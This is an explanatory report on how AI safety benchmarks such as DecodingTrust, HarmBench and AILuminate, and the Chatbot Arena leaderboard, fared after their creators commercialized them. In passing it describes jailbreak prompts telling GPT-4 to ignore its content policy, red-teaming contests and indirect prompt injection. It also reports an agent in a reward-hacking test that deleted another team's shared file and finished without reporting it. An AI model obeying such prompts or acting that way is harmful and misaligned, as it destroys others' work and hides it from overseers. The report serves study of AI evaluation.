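# What happens to open safety benchmarks when their creators commercialize them

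## What a safety benchmark consists of and how it can be sold

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A safety benchmark (some authors write "trustworthiness benchmark") tests for harmful, biased, insecure or otherwise untrustworthy behavior. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of people who build such tests, describes a safety benchmark as a measure of "a system's propensity to exhibit unsafe behavior", such as misinformation and hate speech.

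Many safety benchmarks started as free academic datasets, and some of their authors later founded companies. Two well-known examples, DecodingTrust and HarmBench, both have company founders among their authors. Creators commercialize a benchmark when they start selling tests, data or protection built on it or on the same expertise. What they can sell depends on the benchmark's parts: the test items, a harness that runs them, a judge that scores the replies, usually a leaderboard that ranks the models, and the upkeep that keeps the rest usable.

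### One item from prompt to score

A test item in a safety benchmark can consist of a prompt, a category and a rule for grading replies. In an invented example, the prompt reads: "Write a five-star review of the Brightside toaster. I've never used one, but I want to post it as a customer." The category is consumer deception. A reply fails if it contains a ready-to-post review that falsely claims first-hand experience, and passes if the model declines or offers to help with something honest.

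The harness is the software, with its settings, that sends the prompt to the model and stores the reply. It may add background instructions, and it sets how much randomness the model may use and how long the reply may be. These settings can change the result. With a limit of twenty words, the harness might record only a friendly opening about the value of honest reviews, and a model that would have gone on to write the fake review would pass. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, recommends ready-made frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot, partly because home-made code introduces its own errors.

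If the model writes a glowing toaster review and adds, "Swap in your own experience before posting," a judge has to decide whether the reply passes. The judge can be a person, a simple program or another language model working from the written rule. Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so large benchmarks tend to use a language model, and the International Network advises checking its verdicts against human ones on a representative sample. Two reasonable judges could disagree about the toaster review, and the tested model would then get different scores for the same behavior.

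If the judge fails 40 of a model's 1,000 replies, the model's violation rate is 4%. Some benchmarks publish that rate directly. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry-backed nonprofit MLCommons, converts it into a grade by comparing it with a reference system's rate. On MLCommons's published scale, a model with half to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference earns "Good", more than 1.5 times earns "Fair", and more than three times earns "Poor". A model with 40 violations is therefore "Fair" if the reference system has 20 on the same number of items, but "Good" if the reference has 40. The leaderboard then shows the model's result alongside those of other models.

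A benchmark needs upkeep after its release. The harness can stop working when a software library changes, or a company can withdraw the model that served as judge. Prompts can also end up in training sets. Models trained on the toaster prompt may learn to refuse to write fake toaster reviews but still write fake kettle reviews, so someone has to write a new item about kettles.

### What "open" and "proprietary" mean, part by part

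People call a benchmark open when they can access any of its parts. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) use a stricter standard, under which the test data, the models' answers and the scoring method are all visible so that outsiders can check and improve them.

For items, openness involves both a download and a licence. A file may sit on a public website under terms that forbid commercial use. Proprietary items are ones whose owner keeps them back or limits by licence what others may do with them. AILuminate has both sorts, and MLCommons' *Technical Users* page lays out four versions of the test:

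- The demo test has 1,200 prompts under CC BY 4.0, a licence that lets anyone copy, alter and even resell the material if they credit the source. It runs offline with an openly available judge.
- The offline practice test has 12,000 prompts under MLCommons' own licence, again with an open judge.
- The online practice test also has 12,000 prompts, but MLCommons' private judge marks the replies.
- The official test combines 12,000 confidential prompts with the private judge, and it is the only version whose results a developer may publish under the MLCommons name.

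The code that runs the benchmark is on GitHub under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Whether the benchmark is open or proprietary therefore depends on the version.

A harness is open if anyone may read, run and modify its source code, though the code may not work. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code of 31 safety benchmarks published between late 2022 and late 2024. Of these, 87% had a public repository and 68% had example scripts that the testers could get working, but only 39% worked without repairs. A judge is open if others can download the model, or at least read the exact instructions it follows. Outsiders cannot recompute the verdicts of a proprietary judge.

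A leaderboard is most open when it publishes the replies behind its scores. Stanford's HELM, a broad academic test suite, does this for nearly all its prompts and outputs. The platform in *aiXamine* (2026) also publishes results prompt by prompt, though a model's provider may submit it privately or hide a finished examination later. A leaderboard can therefore publish detailed results and still lack those that providers chose to withhold. Open upkeep means that changes are recorded publicly and outsiders can contribute to them. Under proprietary upkeep, the owner alone decides what to fix and who receives the repaired version.

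Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, divide a benchmark differently, into its content (prompts, answer keys, scoring rules) and its design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does). They want the content to be private and the design public, as with the SAT, the American college admission test, whose questions are secret but whose specifications and validity studies are public.

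### Contamination, private test sets and reproducibility

The usual reason for closing the items is contamination. Test items or close copies reach a model's training data, or the model can look them up during the test, so the score partly reflects memory or lookup. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "solution contamination" for any improper access to the answer, which includes both routes. Its examples include models that searched the internet for walkthroughs of the challenge they were attempting. There is a separate literature on how common contamination is and how much it inflates scores.

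A private test set consists of items that the evaluator withholds from the public and from model developers. Withholding them completely is hard because, as Truong and colleagues point out, an evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet must send every prompt to the company that runs it, and the company could keep a copy. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but these are usually its most valuable secret. Evaluators have mostly relied on contracts and promises not to log prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial that used a sealed computing environment as a technical substitute. In it, the evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the prompts.

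A test can keep its data secret without being commercial. For example, NIST's AITE program tests volunteers' models on hidden data and posts the results publicly, according to NIST's *FAQs*.

Reproducibility is the ability of outsiders to rerun a test and get the same result. An open benchmark makes this possible but does not guarantee it. For the toaster item, outsiders would need the prompt, the harness with its settings, the judge, and the same version of the model. The International Network advises evaluators to record all of these and to keep full logs of the model's replies and the judge's verdicts. Practice is well behind this advice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

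### Who keeps an open benchmark running

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and the supplier has no practical way to exclude anyone. A downloadable benchmark is close to a public good, because a thousand laboratories can run it without using it up and its author cannot charge them.

The fit is imperfect because a benchmark, unlike a lighthouse, becomes less useful when it is made public. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues assumes that models will soon absorb any prompt he publishes, so he gives each of his datasets an estimated "expiration date". If he is right, benchmarks have to be replaced regularly, and free downloads bring in no money to cover the cost.

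He was also the only one of the five interviewees who regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They cited the time, the expense and the lack of any incentive, and one had meant to keep improving his but never learned whether anybody was using it. Five people, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, are thin evidence for a whole field, but Chu and colleagues' larger study also suggests that there is little incentive to maintain a benchmark. Among their 31 benchmarks, citation rate correlated strongly (0.71) with the most prominent author's h-index, a measure of citation record. They found no significant link between citations and the quality or maintenance of the code.

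They also found that papers with runnable code drew more citations than papers with no accessible code, so the academic reward system does seem to favor a benchmark that works. Benchmark authors also updated their repositories more often than other researchers publishing on the same topics. Neglect is probably common in academic software, and benchmark authors are, if anything, slightly better at maintenance than their colleagues. But neglect harms a benchmark more than it harms a paper that nobody needs to rerun. Researchers get credit for publications and citations, so one who spends a year replacing outdated benchmark items has little to show a hiring committee. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add in *Benchmarking is Broken* that dataset work of any kind has lower status in machine learning than new models.

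Public funding or a coalition of organizations could pay for a benchmark's upkeep. Otherwise, its maintainers would have to find customers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for publicly funded evaluation, modeled on national standards laboratories and legally independent of the companies being tested. MLCommons draws on a coalition that includes Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG.

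### Six ways to earn money from a benchmark

**Paid private testing.** A developer about to release a model, or a company choosing between models, pays an evaluator to run hidden test items and report the results. The items must stay secret from the developer, who could otherwise train on them, and the buyer will often want the report kept secret too. MLCommons (2026) has announced such a service, "Benchmarking-as-a-Service", with practice runs for tuning a model and official runs for a verified result. A customer can also commission a new test. The research group Epoch AI, for example, offers partners custom benchmark development and model evaluation. The contract for a commissioned test settles who may see the items.

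**Subscriptions to fresh items.** The buyer is a safety team that retests its system every month or quarter and wants prompts that are new to the model. The seller must keep new items secret until delivery, and afterwards from everyone who has not paid. Once the items are delivered, a subscriber can train on them, which spoils them as a test but also creates demand for the next batch.

**Sale of training data.** Developers now train models partly on tasks that a program scores. Epoch AI describes such a task as a prompt plus a grader, and a benchmark item has the same two parts. Someone who can write the toaster item and its scoring rule can therefore write thousands of similar ones for training. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, puts the price of simulated websites for training AI agents at about $20,000 each and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Those websites teach agents to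 click through pages, and safety data may sell for more or less. The seller has to keep the purchased data secret from the buyer's competitors and the test items secret from the buyer. Scale AI has to do both, because it sells training data to model developers and also ranks their models on private tests.

**Sale of guardrails.** A guardrail is a filter or monitor that blocks harmful inputs and outputs, and its buyer is a company that runs a chatbot or agent for its own customers. A benchmark's judge is easily turned into a guardrail, since it already labels harmful replies and only has to do so before the user sees them. MLCommons uses Llama Guard as the judge in its demo test and, on the same page, describes it as a guardrail tool. Vendors have a reason to hide the filter and the attacks they have collected, since an attacker with a copy can try variations in private until one gets through.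 Llama Guard is openly available, which suggests that this secrecy is a business and defensive choice rather than a technical necessity.

**Certification.** A developer or software vendor pays for a mark that reassures its own customers. MLCommons plans a risk label to help non-specialists decide what to buy. The official test items must stay secret, but the criteria should be public, because purchasers learn very little from a label if they don't know its criteria. The certifier is largely selling a name, so MLCommons holds AILuminate as a trademark and restricts the publication of unofficial results under it, even though anyone may download the code.

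**Sale of the whole company.** A security firm, a large software company or a model developer may buy the company, including its staff, unreleased test items, judge, customer contracts and records of past tests. The records are the most sensitive part because they describe weaknesses in other companies' products. The CC BY 4.0 and Apache 2.0 licences are irrevocable, so copies already released under them remain free after the sale, but the new owner can decline to release the next version.

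The table compares these six models across the five parts of a benchmark. Its entries are based on what each seller has to protect, but a particular company may close more than its business requires.

| Business model | Items | Harness | Judge | Leaderboard and results | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid private testing | Closed | Can stay open | Often closed | Closed unless the customer agrees to publish | Closed |
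| Subscriptions to fresh items | Closed to non-subscribers | Can stay open | Can stay open | Can stay open | Closed to non-subscribers |
| Sale of training data | Training items closed to non-buyers; test items closed to buyers as well | Often sold with the items | Sold with the items as the grader | Can stay open | Closed to non-buyers |
| Sale of guardrails | Collected attacks often closed | Can stay open | Often closed, where it doubles as the filter | Can stay open | Goes into the product |
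| Certification | Official items closed | Can stay open | Often closed | Official results open if the applicant publishes; use of the name restricted | Closed for official items |
| Sale of the whole company | New owner decides; openly licensed copies stay free | Same as items | Same as items | New owner decides; customers' records closed | New owner decides |

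## From published benchmark to company product: DecodingTrust, HarmBench and others

Some of the researchers behind DecodingTrust (2023) and HarmBench (2024) later helped build two companies, Virtue AI and Gray Swan, that sell testing and guardrails. The companies don't seem to have withdrawn the free benchmarks. The main change is in where new test items, attacks and results go.

### DecodingTrust

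By June 2023, researchers were already proposing to use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in healthcare and finance, but most tests of trustworthiness covered only one property at a time. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), released that month, tested both models on eight properties. Its 19 authors came mainly from the University of Illinois, Stanford and Berkeley, with others at Microsoft and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

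In many of its tests, DecodingTrust compared a model's behavior on ordinary inputs with its behavior on inputs designed to mislead it. To test for toxic language, for example, it had each model continue about 1,200 harmless sentence openings, 25 times each. Under a plain instruction to be helpful, GPT-4 produced at least one toxic continuation for 0.3% of the openings. When GPT-4 was told to ignore OpenAI's content policy and be rude, the figure rose to 100%. GPT-3.5's figure rose from 1.2% to 99%.

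GPT-4 was usually the better model on standard tests but often the easier one to mislead. The authors suspect that this is because it follows instructions more precisely, including bad ones. Their score for machine ethics, which measures whether a model recognizes immoral acts, is a good example. It is the average of four percentages:

- the model's accuracy on moral questions without worked examples
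- its accuracy with worked examples
- the share of immoral acts that it still recognizes under jailbreaking prompts, which try to talk a model out of its training
- the share that it still recognizes when the description makes excuses, for instance by calling the act unintentional

GPT-4's four scores were 96.1, 97.8, 45.5 and 67.0, which average 76.6. GPT-3.5 was slightly less accurate on the plain questions (92.7 and 95.0) but much harder to fool (80.1 and 77.7), so its average was higher, at 86.4.

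A later revision of the paper added open models, including a small version of Meta's Llama 2. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Perspective | What it tests | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (7B, chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic text after ordinary and provoking prompts | 47.0 | 41.0 | 80.0 |
| Stereotype bias | Agreement with stereotypes about groups of people | 87.0 | 77.0 | 97.6 |
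| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy on text altered to cause mistakes | 56.7 | 64.0 | 51.0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Unfamiliar writing styles and questions about recent events | 73.6 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Accuracy when worked examples in the prompt are misleading | 81.3 | 77.9 | 55.5 |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal information | 70.1 | 66.1 | 97.4 |
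| Machine ethics | Recognition of immoral acts | 86.4 | 76.6 | 40.6 |
| Fairness | Equal predictions across demographic groups | 77.6 | 63.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 scores lower than GPT-3.5 on six of the eight perspectives. Llama 2 leads on four. Its perfect fairness score is less impressive than it looks, because the score measures how far a model's predictions differ between groups, and a model that gives everyone the same answer gets 100. Three other small open models also scored 100, and the authors warn that a high fairness score can go with poor predictions.

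In the privacy tests, both models could reproduce email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of a bankrupt company's emails. The authors concluded that the archive was very likely in the training data. When given a few example pairs of names and addresses, the models extracted addresses up to 100 times more accurately if they also had the target's email domain.

DecodingTrust reports the scores for every perspective, so readers can check the paper's summary against them. The summary wrongly credits GPT-4 with the best result on misleading demonstrations. In the paper's table, GPT-3.5 is ahead by 81.3 to 77.9.

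DecodingTrust's items and code were public from the start, and the authors set up a website with a leaderboard. The dataset's licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, adds one condition to the CC BY terms: anyone who shares an adapted version must use the same licence. A company could therefore adapt the benchmark into a private test and run it in-house without publishing anything. The benchmark was not entirely open, however, because it judged toxicity with Perspective API, an online service that the authors did not control.

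DecodingTrust promised free maintenance, including correcting errors, updating the leaderboard and accepting outside contributions through GitHub, and named Boxin Wang and Bo Li as responsible for it. The paper also said that new prompts, which the platform could generate automatically, would be withheld for later evaluations so that nobody could train a model to pass the test. The plan to keep new prompts private therefore dates from the original academic paper.

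Researchers still cite DecodingTrust. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, describes it as one of the first holistic evaluation protocols for proprietary models. The review also notes that such frameworks capture trustworthiness at a single point in time. DecodingTrust's main results are for two models from March 2023.

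### Virtue AI

Three of DecodingTrust's authors, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, founded Virtue AI with Carlos Guestrin. Li, one of the benchmark's two maintainers, became chief executive. In April 2025 the company announced $30 million in funding, led by the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Walden Catalyst. It said its technology builds directly on research that includes an award-winning paper by its co-founders on multiple vulnerabilities in foundation models (large general-purpose models). Virtue AI didn't name the paper in the announcement, but DecodingTrust fits the description.

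The company sells three products. VirtueRed automatically attacks a customer's AI system to look for failures in more than 320 risk categories, including privacy leaks and jailbreaks. VirtueGuard is a set of guardrail models for text, images, audio, video and code. Virtue AI presents the third product, VirtueAgent, as an agent that interprets a company's security policies and the relevant regulations. Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* describes it as a guardrail for autonomous agents, and it may be both.

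The increase from eight perspectives to 320 categories is hard to interpret, because each DecodingTrust perspective already contained several scenarios and a category could be as narrow as one kind of complaint. Virtue AI also advertises VirtueGuard as more than 30 times faster than alternatives, with 40–50% better performance. It names neither the alternatives nor the test, so readers can't check those figures as they can check DecodingTrust's table.

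But the products do things that a fixed academic dataset can't. One of the founders' motivating examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer about a nonexistent bereavement discount that the airline was then legally obliged to honor. A general benchmark has no item about one airline's discount policy, so someone has to test that particular chatbot, and do so again when the policy or the underlying model changes. The products can also block a bad reply before it reaches a customer, whereas DecodingTrust could only document that GPT-4 was easy to mislead. Uber was using Virtue AI's guardrails for this by the time of the funding announcement.

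Money also pays for staff. Virtue AI had 20 people in April 2025 and, according to Axios, planned to grow to around 50 that year. DecodingTrust had two named maintainers, and the paper mentions no budget for their time.

The biggest change is who sees the results. DecodingTrust ranked named models on a public website. VirtueRed tests a customer's system continuously and sends its findings to that customer's security team. Keeping the findings private makes sense for a bank whose chatbot can be made to leak account details, and Virtue AI would have few customers if it published them. But several of its customers are frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. A weakness in one of their models can affect everyone who uses it, and the public may never hear of it.

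It is less clear what happened to the new prompts that DecodingTrust planned to withhold. They may have stayed at the university or gone into VirtueRed, or few may ever have been written. Virtue AI's announcement doesn't mention them. The founders clearly brought their expertise to the company, but there is no comparable evidence that they brought the prompts.

### HarmBench and the Center for AI Safety

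By early 2024 researchers had published many automated methods for getting chatbots to comply with harmful requests, but nobody could tell which worked best. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers, which rarely compared the same methods. Most setups covered fewer than 100 harmful behaviors.

HarmBench contains 510 behaviors. Its authors had GPT-4 condense the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, which several of them used as a guide while writing behaviors by hand. The behaviors cover seven subject areas, from cybercrime to misinformation. Of these, 200 are short self-contained requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a background passage and 110 come with an image. The authors included the last two kinds partly because a search engine can't easily answer a request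 that depends on a specific document or picture, which makes them a sensible choice for testing what AI adds to the danger.

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of an attack's attempts that get the model to produce the harmful behavior. HarmBench found that this rate depended heavily on the length of the model's reply, which earlier papers had not standardized. Changing the length could move the rate by up to 30%, so comparisons between papers meant very little. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

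The authors also tested the judges. They tried out candidate judges on three kinds of awkward reply:

- replies in which the model refuses at first and then complies anyway
- random harmless paragraphs
- replies that are harmful but have nothing to do with the request

A good judge should count only the first kind as a successful attack. Many judges in earlier work failed on these cases. HarmBench came with its own judge, which others can download. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), it agrees with human verdicts about as well as GPT-4 does.

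Mazeika and colleagues then ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. No attack worked against all of them, no defense stopped every attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. They also used HarmBench to develop a training method that made a model more resistant to attack, and reported better results against one well-known automated attack than any earlier method had achieved. The 2026 review describes this link between testing and training as especially valuable.

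To discourage cheating, HarmBench set aside 100 behaviors for development and 410 for the final test, and prohibited tuning attacks or defenses on those 410. But all 510 were public, so the rule relied on honesty and couldn't prevent a developer's web crawler from picking up the file by accident.

HarmBench came largely from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that also contributed to DecodingTrust. Seven of the twelve authors, including the center's executive Dan Hendrycks, listed it as an affiliation, and its GitHub account hosts the code. Another author, Bo Li, was later at Virtue AI.

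A year later, the Center had apparently stopped developing the benchmark. In a March 2025 forum post, *Expanding HarmBench*, racinkc1 (2025) wrote that someone at the Center had said no follow-up was planned but had given the poster's group its blessing to extend the work. The data was still on GitHub then. One person's account of a private exchange is weak evidence, but it fits what most of Li and colleagues' interviewees reported about their own benchmarks. A nonprofit can leave a benchmark as it is because it has moved on to its next project, without any commercial reason.

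### Gray Swan's connection to HarmBench

Gray Swan is a separate company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University that launched publicly in July 2024, five months after the HarmBench paper. Its May 2026 funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), names Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter as co-founders, neither of whom is a HarmBench author. The company is connected to HarmBench through Andy Zou, who worked on the benchmark and has since co-written many papers with Fredrikson and Kolter, and through Hendrycks, who had a financial stake in the company.

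That stake drew criticism almost immediately. The Center's lobbying arm had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that would have required audits. Pirate Wires (2024), an outlet critical of the bill, reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan and could profit if the bill created demand for its tools. Within a week, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company also said it took no position on the bill and would never become a compliance auditor.

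Gray Swan has since moved somewhat closer to that business. On a sales page for model developers, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers evaluations with documentation "that satisfies regulators and auditors". The company now uses regulation as a selling point, but it hasn't broken its word, because supplying evidence to an auditor is different from being one.

Gray Swan also uses HarmBench in its marketing. Its research page, *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*, calls HarmBench "the leading benchmark" for harmful outputs and presents years of such research as the basis of the company's products. The page lists work going back to 2018, well before the company existed, including papers by people who don't appear to have worked there. It also lists DecodingTrust, although Bo Li, that paper's last-named author, runs a company that also sells red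 teaming and guardrails. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan*, an investor's pitch, goes further, claiming that the company "started by publishing the research" that defined the field. Given the dates, this is false for HarmBench.

Nobody has bought or sold HarmBench, which remains free in a nonprofit's GitHub account. Two companies can cite it because people connected with both helped write it. The companies mostly gain reputation from it. A customer who can't judge the quality of a private test may reasonably trust people whose public test other researchers have used and criticized.

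### Where Gray Swan's new attacks go

A benchmark like HarmBench needs new attacks because developers defend their models against old ones. Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from the Arena, a series of public contests in which people win prizes for making AI models break their rules. (It is unrelated to Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models answered better.) Between September 2024 and early December 2026, the company ran 19 challenges on 147 models and paid out more than $1 million. One challenge in November 2026 drew 4,508 participants, who made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them.

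According to Link, the Arena has produced more than a million high-quality records of attacks, and Gray Swan uses them to train the models behind Shade, which automatically tests a customer's AI system, and Cygnal, a guardrail. On these figures, the company has paid about a dollar in prizes per record, which is cheap for training data used in two products.

However, running the contests takes continuing work that a free benchmark's creators probably couldn't keep up for two years on a research grant. Fredrikson told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that participants in the first contest could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The best participant was a Melbourne lawyer. Models have become much more robust since then, and many are now agents that browse the web and act for their users. Attacking them takes more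 technical skill, and each contest needs a realistic simulated environment that the agent can't escape. Fredrikson said the community of about 15,000 would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep it engaged.

Gray Swan publishes some of the results. In March 2026 it released findings from a contest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Its *Latest News* reports 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, each of which failed at least some of the time. The company also runs private arenas for frontier labs, where participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

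Model developers can buy further services from Gray Swan, including tests by hand-picked Arena participants. Customers receive transcripts, severity ratings and the raw data from every attempt. Gray Swan draws on HarmBench for its reputation, but its sales page describes the evaluation work as "Not adapted from public datasets". Both can be true, because a free benchmark can still support a testing company's reputation after every developer has seen the items and they have become less useful for testing.

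### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public website, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The benchmarks deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and with more ordinary ones, such as flattery and manipulative design. Gray Swan's researchers write the test items and keep them private so that they stay out of training data. The Arena supplies attacks for the tests. The company promises to publish every result and releases the charts and their data under CC BY 4.0.

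The tracker tests, for example, for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats by satisfying the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant run five times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The tracker's score is the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, averaged over all 25. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%.

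A gap that large probably reflects a real difference between the models. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because outsiders can't read the scenarios and decide for themselves whether the behavior was cheating. An agent that deletes a shared file might be careless rather than dishonest, and the rate depends on how the judge classifies such cases. With HarmBench, anyone who doubted a verdict could look up the behavior and run the judge again.

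Coverage is uneven as well. At launch, the tests on chemical and biological misuse each included 54 models, while the reward-hacking test included 20. GPT-6.2 Astra had 16 results, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which came out a day later, had eight. Gray Swan's promise to publish every result doesn't oblige it to run every test on every model.

The tracker links to a policy on independence, which matters because Link lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the users of Gray Swan's platform. The tracker's changelog entry for 2 December also mentions results for a Nemotron model labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If the label means that Gray Swan modified the model, the company is grading its own work in the same rankings as models from unrelated developers.

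The tracker is much better maintained than the older benchmarks, with a dated list of changes, a way to report errors and results for models only weeks old. HarmBench's items are public, but according to the forum poster no successor is on the way. In December 2026 the tracker is the better source on which current models are easiest to misuse, though HarmBench is better for learning exactly what a score means.

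### Do old datasets stay open while new work closes?

The evidence supports the first half of this hypothesis fairly well. DecodingTrust's licence is irrevocable, and HarmBench was still available a year after publication, eight months after Gray Swan's launch. The companies would also gain very little by closing either benchmark. Developers have had years to train on the items, so they no longer work as a secret test, while a free and much-cited benchmark still brings its creators publicity.

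Gray Swan keeps its new benchmark items private and uses attacks from its contests to train products that it sells. It publishes its tracker and some contest findings, but gives the detailed records of commissioned tests to the customers who commissioned them. Virtue AI gives its test results to its customers. "Behind a contract" therefore fits the commissioned tests well but the tracker poorly, because anyone can see the tracker's scores for free.

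It is harder to say how much of this the companies caused. DecodingTrust planned to withhold new prompts anyway, which would have been possible without selling anything. Publishing a large collection of working attacks would also be risky whoever owned it. Commercialization adds another reason for secrecy, since a competitor could use the attacks to train a rival guardrail. That reason could well outlast the others. Once developers have fixed the weakness behind an attack, publishing the attack does little harm, but it may still be useful as training data, so a company has less reason to release it than a university would.

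The two cases are also less independent than they look, because Li, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika worked on both benchmarks and the companies sell similar products to some of the same kinds of customer. Together, the cases are closer to a single example than to a sample of the field.

Gray Swan's own record is some evidence against the hypothesis. Since the launch, its researchers have continued to publish benchmark papers, including AgentHarm (October 2024), on harmful behavior by AI agents, and D-REX (September 2025), on models that reason deceptively while giving harmless-looking answers. In the 2024 statement about Hendrycks, Gray Swan said it routinely releases software libraries and models to the community. A company can evidently sell private tests and still contribute to open research. It also has commercial reasons to do so, because publications attract customers and make it easier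 to hire academics. But those reasons, like academic incentives, favor writing new papers over maintaining old datasets.

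## Chatbot Arena before and after it became a company

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not whether a model is safe, so a charming reply that contains dangerous advice can win a vote. It is relevant to safety benchmarks because its change from university project to company is unusually well documented. Its operators have published their rules on several dates, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presents data on the leaderboard from the last months before the operators formed a company in April 2025. The project was later renamed LMArena, and the company is now called Arena.

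### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt, receives replies from two anonymous models, and votes for the better reply or declares a tie. Visitors therefore both supply the test items and judge the replies. New prompts arrive every day, so the test items are never fixed, and the site is a benchmark only in a loose sense.

A simple win rate would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. Since December 2023 the leaderboard has used the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for estimating skill from contests between pairs. It gives every model a strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the probability that a user prefers A is

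P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The software finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely and converts them to a chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A model rated 1300 should therefore beat one rated 1200 in 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 64% of votes. The 1200 model should beat one rated 1100 equally often, and the 1300 model should beat the 1100 model 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared those two directly.

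Because of that last inference, the operators don't have to match up every pair among hundreds of models. But it works only if the votes behind each rating are a fair sample, a chain of shared opponents connects all the models, and the prompts stay similar enough over time that old and new votes measure the same skills.

### From a Berkeley project to a $3.1 billion company

Chatbot Arena began under LMSYS, a collaboration between researchers at Berkeley and four other universities. The earliest recorded votes date from April 2023, and the site launched publicly in May. LMArena describes the original team as "just a handful of PhD students and undergrads". The site had 800,000 votes when the team wrote the 2024 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, and more than 3 million by April 2025. By then developers, journalists and academics were citing its rankings.

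That month the team announced it was starting a company. Some members had recently graduated and wanted to keep working on the site, which users described as "janky" and "laggy". The founders admitted they hadn't fully worked out a business model, but they expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations. In May 2025 LMArena raised $100 million in seed funding, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by UC Investments, which manages the money of the University of California system, where the project began.

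Later in 2025 the company launched its first commercial service, AI Evaluations. According to LMArena's *New Product*, customers get detailed evaluations based on users' votes, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery dates. In January 2026 LMArena raised another $150 million. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a valuation of $1.7 billion, triple what it had been seven months earlier.

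The company's annualized revenue (a recent period's income scaled up to a full year) was $30 million in January. By late June it had reached $100 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its three rounds total $450 million, far more than a university group could expect in grants for a leaderboard.

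### What the company promised and what it releases

In its first announcement, the company promised to stay "neutral, open, and accessible to everyone" and never to bias the leaderboard for or against any model provider. When it launched the paid service, it promised more specifically to evaluate all models by the same method, reserve "a sizable portion" of its sampling for public and open-source models, and keep "key datasets" public. The company decides which datasets are key, so it can keep that last promise while releasing much less than it collects.

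The table compares what the project released before and after April 2025.

| Part | Before the company | Since the company |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | About 2 million, cast from April 2023 to August 2024; about 90% had no prompts or replies, only the models, the winner and a few labels | "A fraction" of the data, released periodically |
| Prompts and replies | Sets of about 33,000 and 106,000 conversations | Among others, 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 |
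| Ranking code | Public, as part of a larger code package | Public, as a separate package called Arena-Rank (December 2025) |
| Past leaderboards | Individual snapshots | The whole history as one dataset (April 2026) |
| Changes to the rules | Blog posts and policy pages | A dated log since July 2025 |
| Tests of unreleased models | Left out of the released data | Results go privately to the provider |

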